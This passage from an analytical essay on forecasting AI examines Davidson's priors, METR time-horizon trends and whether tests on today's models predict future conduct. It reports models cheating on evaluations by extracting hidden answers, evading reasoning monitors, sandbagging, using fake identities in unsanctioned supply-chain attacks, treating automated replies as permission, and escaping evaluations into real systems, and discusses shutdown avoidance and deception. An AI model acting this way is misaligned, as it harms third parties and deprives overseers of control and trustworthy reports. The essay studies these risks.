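The count of failures depends on when the trials began. Davidson tried 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. He also tried 1650, when philosophers were starting to represent thought as a system of symbols, and 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work. With p at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.8% for a start in 2000, 4.2% for 1956, 2.3% for 1650 and 0.22% for 5000 BC. But technology progressed far less in a Bronze Age year than in a recent one. If he weights the years by progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 modern years, and the chance for a 5000 BC start rises to 3.1%.

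Changing the unit of a trial makes more difference. Instead of calendar years, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI as a trial. He chose p with typical research fields in mind, and takes their growth rate to be 4.3% a year, the long-run growth of American research. The number of AI papers was growing by about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half typical years. The 64 years without success then count as about 159 failures and the next sixteen years as about 40 trials, which makes the chance of success 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%. The extra failures lower the chance per trial, but the extra future trials raise the total chance by more.

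He also counts each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest system so far. For this he has to guess how much computing power is equivalent to a given amount of research, and how much companies will spend, so the person in isolation now needs a forecast of AI investment as well as a count of failures. With p derived from 1/300 and one doubling of research treated as equivalent to five doublings of computing power, he gets 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. After adding some speculative comparisons with the computation done by brains and by evolution, he arrives at about 15%.

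### The central estimate and its critics

Davidson's central estimate is an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and he thinks reasonable choices give anything from 1% to 18%. He starts with 30% weight on each of the three units and 10% on AGI being impossible, then shifts weight towards the assumptions that best predicted that AGI would not exist by 2020. He acknowledges that he set the starting weights by intuition.

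He also calculated that the 8% should drop to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, mostly because fewer years would be left. In the yearly version with p at 1/300, five more failures lower the chance for the next year only from 1/364 to 1/369, while the window shrinks from sixteen years to eleven. The calculation doesn't account for what AI systems learned to do during those five years.

Hanson (2020) notes in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* that the introduction to an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear, so a reader who trusts the mathematics can skip the rest. The assumption that most needs attention here is the constant chance of success. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains the model as yearly trials, each with the same unknown probability of producing AGI. Taken literally, this is false, because nobody could have built AGI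 in 1957, and the chance presumably rose as computers improved.

Davidson concedes this and discusses the objection at length in his reply to a review by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He tested a model in which AGI needs several independent parts, so that success in the early years is very unlikely. Holding the chance of success within a century fixed, he found that requiring two parts raises the 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The change is modest because the model includes no information about how many parts are already finished. A forecaster who has that information can reach a very different answer. Suppose three independent parts are still missing after 64 years of work on each. Even if Laplace's rule gives each part a 20% chance of being finished by 2036, the chance of finishing all three by then is 0.8%. A little reliable knowledge of how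 AI research is going would outweigh the whole record of failure, and it could also raise the estimate.

Another academic reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability distribution, because a forecaster should distinguish a coin she knows to be fair from one whose bias is completely unknown. The framework can represent the unknown coin with a wide distribution, like Anna's in the earlier example, but it can't represent Ben's refusal to settle on a number. People like Ben can use an interval-valued version of the rule of succession, which starts from a set of distributions.

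### A run of harmless AI models

The formula works just as well when "success" is something terrible. Suppose companies have released 200 AI models and none has caused a catastrophe.

| Chance assigned to the first model | Chance that the next model causes a catastrophe | Chance that at least one of the next 200 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 0.50% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 0.33% | 40% |
| 1/1000 | 0.083% | 14% |
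| 1/10,000 | 0.0098% | 1.9% |

Even taken at face value, these numbers are less reassuring than a record of 200 models without a catastrophe might seem. That record is fairly good evidence that the next model won't cause one, but much weaker evidence that none of the next 200 will, unless the forecaster already thought catastrophe very unlikely.

They also depend on the next model being exchangeable with the earlier ones, which means that the order of the models makes no difference to their joint probability. The formula builds this in by using the same q for every trial. With three models and Laplace's even spread, the probability that only the first causes a catastrophe is the average of q(1 − q)², which is 1/12, and the probability that only the third does is the same. If the first model can barely write a paragraph and the third could run a government, assigning 1/12 to both assumes that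 the third model's abilities make it no more likely to cause a catastrophe. People who worry about advanced AI deny that assumption.

We can't settle this disagreement from the record, because both sides expect 200 harmless releases from weak models, just as "docile" and "docile while weak" both fitted the shutdown tests. A forecaster could change the unit, as Davidson did for research effort, and count doublings in computing power instead of models. But she would have to assume that every doubling carries the same chance of catastrophe. That assumption is wrong if systems resist only once they would win, because the chance would stay near zero for many doublings and then jump.

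Davidson defines the starting date as a time such that failures before it are very weak evidence about the chance of success after it. A model that could not have overpowered anyone is like a year before AI research began, so it shouldn't be counted as a trial. For a takeover by AI systems able to defeat the people in charge, n is therefore zero, and the formula returns p, the number the forecaster chose. For harm that existing models could already do, such as wrecking a company's computer network, the 200 releases do count as trials, and the record deserves some weight.

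Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the next model is exchangeable with the others, uses p = 1/1000 if it is, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it isn't. Her overall credence is 0.9 × 0.083% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.08%, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the record is irrelevant. Another 200 harmless models would lower it only to 1.06%, if they were equally likely under both views. Evidence that raised her confidence in exchangeability from 90% to 99% would lower her overall credence to 0.18%. To get such evidence, researchers would have to find out how models' behaviour changes as they become more capable, which they can't learn by counting harmless releases.

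## Extending the trend in what AI systems can do

Davidson's isolated forecaster knew how much effort had gone into AI but nothing about what the systems could do. Other forecasters can look at what the systems do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, estimates the time horizons of a series of models starting in 2019. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon has grown so regularly that people extend the trend to systems nobody has built.

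### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, though METR has to estimate some lengths. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. An AI model then attempts every task six times, using tools and a program that lets it work step by step.

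Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve uses the logarithm of the human time. That is the same as saying

odds of success = (h/t)^k,

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the odds are even whatever k is.

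Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the 50% horizon is also 4 times the 80% horizon, so k is about 1. On this curve, the model would complete a one-hour task 94% of the time and a 64-hour task 20% of the time. It would reach 99% only on tasks of ten minutes or less.

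In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that a graph drawn at that level doesn't address reliability at all. The ten-minute figure supports his objection. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately, but it expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate because the 50% and 80% trends look alike. If so, a forecaster who requires 80% success has to wait two more doublings but can assume the same growth rate.

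The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI system works on them, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The system's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours by one of METR's estimates. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

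### One series, several doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) released new estimates for 14 models, using a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The table shows five of these estimates. The sixth row is a later METR estimate reported by Timothy Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
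| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026, so the January values are slightly out of date.

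*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. An exponential, which has a constant doubling time, fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also considered a curve that levels off, but rejected it because growth had shown no sign of slowing and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, but they don't show that there is none.

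Suppose a forecaster wants to know when some model will have a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Starting from 16 hours, that takes log₂(2,000/16) doublings, or about seven. METR's January release gives three rates:

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years |

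Counting from May 2026, the answers are early 2030, late 2028 and early 2028. All three come from the same dataset, and they differ because the forecaster has to decide which past models the next ones will resemble. This is the same reference class problem as in the example of the 60-year-old smokers. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in December 2024. Training models to reason at length may have changed the process behind the growth, which would make the years before 2024 a poor guide. But growth in 2024 and 2025 may also have been unusually fast by chance, in which case a forecast based on those years would be unreliable.

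The shortest window also contains the fewest models. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which works out at 2.0 to 3.1 years, but its table has no interval for the doubling time since 2024. The intervals only allow for chance in the selection of tasks and in the test runs, so a forecast based on the wrong window can fall well outside them. More data haven't closed the gap between windows so far. Poleg, who charts METR's results on his site *Old/New*, lists later fits of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

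The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. With the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which would put the working year 3.2 years away instead of 2.5. METR's new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement and probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but nobody has defined the population of tasks that either set is supposed to represent.

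Norton would ask which fact makes the past rate a guide to the future one. An obvious candidate is that the cause of the growth will continue, but people disagree about what the cause is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is now speeding up AI research and development (R&D). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it, even the 89-day rate could be too slow, and the AI 2027 model includes this possibility. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who instead attribute much of the acceleration to greater spending and other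 inputs. On that view, the growth depends on budgets, which can't keep doubling indefinitely.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on which models people count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, without a change in its rate, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

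METR itself has used the trend much more cautiously. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, METR extended the line by six months to get a rough upper bound on further development. It assumed no surprising algorithmic breakthroughs and no trend-breaking increase in computing power. Those assumptions are plausible over six months, which is one or two doublings, but a forecaster needs a much stronger reason to believe them over the roughly seven doublings that multiply the horizon by 125.

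### Measuring the newest models

METR can find a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, only if it has tasks that the model usually fails. The January set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could estimate a lower bound on its horizon fairly well, but not an upper bound. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

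If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it reaches a working year in 3.1 years from a starting point of 5 hours, and in 1.8 years from 66 hours. Both starting points are inside the interval for a single model. METR now warns on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and the calculation above started from 16 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave METR to test before its release in 2026, caused a different problem by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) warns that the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats such attempts. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The lowest and highest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, or over a year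 and a half of progress at the 131-day rate. Adding more long tasks wouldn't remove this gap, because evaluators would still have to decide how to count runs that exploited a bug when measuring a model's ability.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

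### Test tasks and real work

These weaknesses are related to an older criticism of the whole series. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the series provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample. The original paper lists some of the ways the tasks differ from ordinary work: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR also says that the people it times have little background knowledge, like new employees, and so take longer than someone familiar with the project would.

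Part of this complaint doesn't affect the doubling time. If the people METR timed were all three times too slow, every horizon would be three times too long, but it would double just as often. The doubling time is wrong only if the error is proportionally larger on longer tasks, for instance because background knowledge saves an expert 20 minutes on a one-hour task but three weeks on a month-long one. METR has timed people on too few long tasks to rule that out.

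OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides figures from the company's own research that allow a rough comparison. It gives estimated success rates for OpenAI's agents on real tasks, grouped into two bands by how long the tasks take humans. These rates can be converted into horizons by treating each band as a single task length, its geometric midpoint (2.8 or 5.7 hours), and fitting the formula for the odds to both.

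| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two bands provide little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside them. Still, the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling roughly every five months, which is within the range of METR's rates. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam, who compares 80% horizons, concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening quickly. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and finds that estimates based on METR's series are 33 and 41 times too long. He may be right about reliability even if the 50% trend is holding. In that case, METR's expectation that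 the 50% and 80% horizons will grow together would be wrong outside its own tasks. Researchers may also give agents harder or vaguer work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Lowering the starting point to 2.2 hours puts a working year about ten doublings away instead of seven, which delays the forecast by only about a year if each doubling takes 131 days. The disagreement about the growth rate affects the forecast more because it applies to every doubling.

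### Abrupt abilities and smooth curves

Even a reliable trend in one measure may not predict a particular ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

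Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model earns a point only if every digit is right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80%, 95% and 99%, its score rises from 0.1% to 11%, 60% and 90%, so gradual improvement looks like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer et al. gave partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared. Partial credit doesn't help someone who needs the whole answer to be right, unless she knew in advance which underlying quantity to track.

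Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely.

On two recent benchmarks, extending the early percentages in a straight line would have given badly wrong forecasts. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026, 30% in July and 63% in early September. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 98% in September 2026, though Epoch AI corrected the set in between.

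The ARC-AGI-3 scores follow a much smoother trend when expressed as odds. The odds of success grew about 86-fold between March and July, and the same monthly rate predicts a score of 66% for early September, close to the actual 63%. But three scores are a weak test, and a forecaster in March had only one. The September score also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra, which scored the 63%, scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

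Combining many benchmarks gives a steadier series. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Extending a straight line through those two points gives 166 for early September. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166. It scored 170 on the mathematical part of the index but only 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The trend predicted Astra's overall score but not how its scores would differ between abilities. Epoch AI has also analyzed whether progress has accelerated. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to other work.

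### Ability without aims

A forecaster could settle all of these disputes and still not know what a system with a horizon of a working year would try to do, because METR gives a model a task and records whether it succeeds. Two systems could have the same horizon even if one might spend the year writing the software people asked for and the other might spend it copying itself to computers its owners can't reach. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) states that it doesn't attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, which concern how well a model's aims match what people intend.

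The trend can suggest when AI systems might become able to successfully resist being switched off, although a time horizon on software tasks is only a rough guide to whether they would succeed. It gives no reason to expect that systems will be docile in general rather than only while they are weak.

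## Inferring the goals of future systems from experiments on current ones

Researchers put a model in situations where it could get away with lying, cheating or exceeding its instructions, and count how often it does these things. AI researchers disagree about whether the results apply to far more capable systems.

### Findings that outlasted the systems they came from

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argues that experimental findings about current systems often hold for much more advanced ones, even across abrupt gains in ability. One of his cases is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a neural network misreads it. Networks have changed a great deal since researchers discovered these inputs in 2013, and can now learn a new task from a few examples, but as far as Steinhardt knows, all of them are still vulnerable. Training on such inputs is the main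 remedy for all of them, though only a partial one. In another of his cases, researchers found around 2016 that networks given general training first need less data to learn a new task, and that more and better general training reduces the need further. Taken to its extreme, this finding implied that a network could learn a task from a handful of examples, as later networks did.

Steinhardt also draws on biology. The phage group, scientists who studied viruses that infect bacteria, helped found molecular biology, although some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could teach them much about complex organisms. Jacques Monod later used the bacterium *E. coli* to work out how genes regulate one another, and most of the essentials also hold in humans, who have about 30 trillion cells.

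A commenter pointed out that these biologists already knew a lot about humans and could look for mechanisms that humans shared with the organisms they studied. An alien who had only seen *E. coli* might conclude that the intelligent inhabitants of Earth reproduce by splitting in two. AI forecasters are closer to the alien's position. Steinhardt also chose cases that worked and didn't count findings that failed to carry over, so his list shows that findings can apply to very different systems but not how often they do. He accepts that somebody has to work out which generalisation is right and what might make it fail, which is close to Norton's view of induction.

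None of these cases concerns a system's aims, but a prediction of Steinhardt's comes closer. He considers how networks behave when their training hasn't settled what to do. On a scale from 0 (random) to 10 (exactly as intended), he rates their behavior at about 8, provided the training data were varied and the network learned its task well. For example, a network that has only seen American streets will misread French signs, but probably in one of a few natural ways, such as ignoring the words. If there are only a few natural ways to extend a network's training, "do what people want" is probably one of them, and a little extra information would be enough to pick it out.

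Unfortunately, "fool the people who give the rewards" may be another. Steinhardt recognises that developers may be unable to tell these two apart by supervising a network's outputs, and he hopes they can do so with tools for examining its internal workings. He agrees that measurements of a deceptive system much smarter than its makers would be unreliable, and says the task is to avoid ever building one.

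### Many short steps

A second argument for relying on today's tests is that developers don't have to go straight from current systems to vastly more capable ones. They can test each generation, correct its faults and then build a slightly stronger one. Suppose a forecaster is 98% sure that good conduct carries over from one generation to the next. Without any tests, her credence that it lasts through ten generations is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If developers test and correct after every generation, she only has to trust one step at a time, at 98%.

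One commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the danger from superintelligent AI, thought that three years of working with near-human systems would make a takeover look about a third as likely. This is a rough personal estimate of how much it would help to have time to learn from such systems.

The 98% has to apply to every step, including the step from systems that would lose a struggle with their operators to systems that would win. Critics of the argument think this step is unlike the others.

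### Why good conduct might stop carrying over

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, expects a "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts that some system will become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering with little or no specific training in them, but that the good conduct its developers trained into it will not extend to these new situations.

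His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants. The apes couldn't reason about reproduction, so selection gave them hunger and sexual desire, which led them to reproduce anyway. Humans can reason about reproduction, but they didn't adopt it as their overriding aim, and they invented condoms to prevent it. Someone watching the apes might have concluded that natural selection produces creatures devoted to having descendants. That would have described the apes' behaviour fairly well but been wrong about humans.

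Soares also gives a reason to expect the same of AI. Systems trained in many different ways learn the same lessons about how to think accurately, because accurate thinking is useful whatever a system's aims. He sees no comparable force pulling a system's aims towards those its developers intended. A capable system also has a reason to get around limits on its behaviour, since most aims are easier to achieve if nobody switches it off. He imagines a company that trains an AI system to let certain characters remove it from video games. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the system starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives the company where that helps.

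Like the comparison with extinct megafauna, this argument is weakened by its reliance on a single case, since human-level intelligence has evolved only once. Evolution also had no overseer who could examine a generation, notice that its aims had drifted and retrain it, and Soares grants that developers who foresee the problem have a better chance. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, presents the opposite claim that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous systems will be and how closely people will supervise them. The evolution analogy is presumably strongest for a system that nobody supervises.

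Yudkowsky and Soares have since made an argument that doesn't require a sudden jump. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into a period Before, when a system is too weak to kill its makers or resist correction, and a period After, when it could do so if it preferred to. Developers can learn from failed tests only Before, but the results have to hold After. Suppose you are considering making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town. If he behaves well, you have learned little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could still have thrown him out.

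Testers could try to convince a weak system that it has the power to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a test only works on a system gullible enough to be convinced. A later system that has built a weapon or found an escape route, and understands it in detail, is in a different situation. They compare developers' evidence to the evidence for Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions in a huge range of cases but fails at speeds close to that of light. Small discrepancies, such as one in Mercury's orbit, were the only advance warning of this failure.

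But Newtonian mechanics also illustrates Steinhardt's point. It worked for both cannonballs and planets, but broke down when one quantity, speed, became extreme. Both sides can accept this history and still disagree about whether an AI system's ability to win a struggle with people is similarly important to its conduct.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book describes accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. It adds that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. A commenter replied that even if progress is continuous, people must still generalise from failures they can learn from to failures that kill them. That is correct, but gradual progress could still improve the evidence. Systems that could steal money or evade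 some monitors but couldn't take over would give people a chance to see how behaviour changes as misconduct becomes more rewarding. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open, one of which is what happens before the first superhuman system.

### Two hypotheses that fit the same tests

The contrast between "docile" and "docile while weak" extends to conduct in general. Suppose hypothesis A is that AI systems behave well at every level of capability, and hypothesis B is that they behave well until misconduct would succeed. A forecaster with 80% credence in A and 20% in B has odds of 4 to 1 in favor of A. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply these odds by the probability of her observations given A, divided by their probability given B.

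A clean test of a weak system has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. After ten thousand clean tests, her credence in A is still 80%, the same as before she looked at them.

A clean record becomes evidence for A once some of the tested systems might have got away with misconduct. If there is a 10% chance that the latest system could have succeeded, the probability of its good conduct under B is 0.9. The odds then rise to 4/0.9, and her credence in A to 81.6%. So the argument from short steps has some force, but that force comes from the latest steps, where the risk is highest.

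*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) calls the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unfalsifiable. Soares had anticipated this objection in 2022. He didn't count a model's correct answers to moral questions as evidence that alignment is easy, because he expected models to get better at answering them anyway. He admitted that sceptics of his view would probably remain sceptical until it was too late, and called this inconvenient. But someone who believes alignment is easy because of tests on weak systems has the same problem.

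### Evidence that could separate them

A better test would make a system believe that misconduct would succeed. Under A, it behaves well anyway. Under B, it misbehaves if it falls for the trick. How much a clean result is worth depends on how often the trick would work:

| Chance that a B system would fall for the trick | Credence in A after one clean test | Credence in A after ten independent clean tests |
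|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 3% | 80.5% | 84% |
| 30% | 85% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 97.6% | over 99.9% |

The last column is probably too optimistic. A system that recognises one test as a trap is likely to recognise similar ones, so ten tests may provide little more evidence than one.

Models sometimes recognise tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Suppose a B system falls for 30% of the tricks it doesn't recognise and none of those it does. The rise would then lower its chance of falling for a trick from 29% to 24%, with only a small effect on the forecaster's credence, which a clean test would raise to 84% instead of 85%. If awareness reached 90%, though, the chance would be 3%, and the test would be nearly worthless. The result is a reason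 to expect that testers will need more convincing situations for the next generation. But a forecaster can't tell from one training run how quickly awareness will grow over many generations, or from awareness alone what the model would have done unobserved.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the same problem "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of only about the task. OpenAI separately tracks cases where a model acts on this reasoning in ways that undermine the evaluation's result. Its measurements cover only reasoning that the model writes out, so they miss any awareness it doesn't express.

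Researchers could also look inside the model. If they could identify the internal state of a system that thinks it can take over, they wouldn't have to wait for it to act. Yudkowsky and Soares object that researchers would still need a theory connecting the states they can produce in a laboratory with the state of a much more capable system facing a real opportunity. Nobody could fully test that theory beforehand. The objection is much weaker for the next generation of models, whose internal workings may closely resemble those of current ones.

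Researchers can check such methods on deliberately flawed models. One team trains a hidden fault into some models, and another team tries to find out which ones have it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in this way. Suppose that a method finds 80% of the planted faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound models. If it finds nothing in a new model, that result has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B, so the odds of A to B rise from 4 to 18 and the credence in A rises to 95%. But this assumes that faults that arise on their own are as easy to find as planted ones, which is a large assumption for systems many generations on.

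OpenAI ran a related check on GPT-6 Astra by instructing it to evade monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra evaded them when it sandbagged, and sometimes when it carried out sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. A clean transcript is therefore weaker evidence than it was one generation earlier, though these results don't show that Astra wants to hide anything, since OpenAI had told it to.

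### Attacks that nobody asked for

In September 2026 AISI published tests of how models behave when they could reach a goal by attacking something outside the agreed limits. The agents worked on a security test inside a simulation, and AISI recorded whether they completed a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other programs depend on. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

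Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

A forecaster who extrapolated the last two figures as odds would expect about 72% from the next model. But OpenAI's own tests showed the opposite trend. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. A forecaster who extrapolated from those results would expect hardly any misconduct.

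Part of the increase may reflect ability, because AISI's percentages combine willingness to attack with ability to succeed. As an invented example, if both models attempted an attack in 35% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 18% of its attempts and Astra in 83%, they would complete attacks in 6.3% and 29% of runs despite being equally willing to try. Astra is the better attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI told models to break into a well-defended simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. Still, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate, so ability may not account for the whole increase.

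The two sets of tests also put the models in different situations. OpenAI may have trained Astra on situations closer to its own tests than to AISI's. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which evaluations it had built after training, and added that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings. Whatever the reason, a forecaster can't rely on a single test to predict even the next generation's behavior, and shouldn't give either 72% or 0% any weight when forecasting distant generations.

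These attacks fit neither hypothesis exactly. A is false for these models, because they misbehaved. B also describes them poorly, since a system that was waiting until misconduct would succeed would be unlikely to attack in front of testers who could read everything it did. The models seem instead to have pursued their assigned task without taking its limits seriously enough. Developers can see this kind of fault and train against it, but such training could produce either a model that respects limits or one that breaks them only when nobody will notice. Either would explain a fall from 48% to 0%, so the improvement gives the forecaster no reason to favor one hypothesis over the other.

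AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation. But models have also attacked real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cybersecurity evaluations.

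AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July, in evaluations that gave agents access to the live internet. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so the counts are a weak basis for estimating a rate. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of a real project as part of a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

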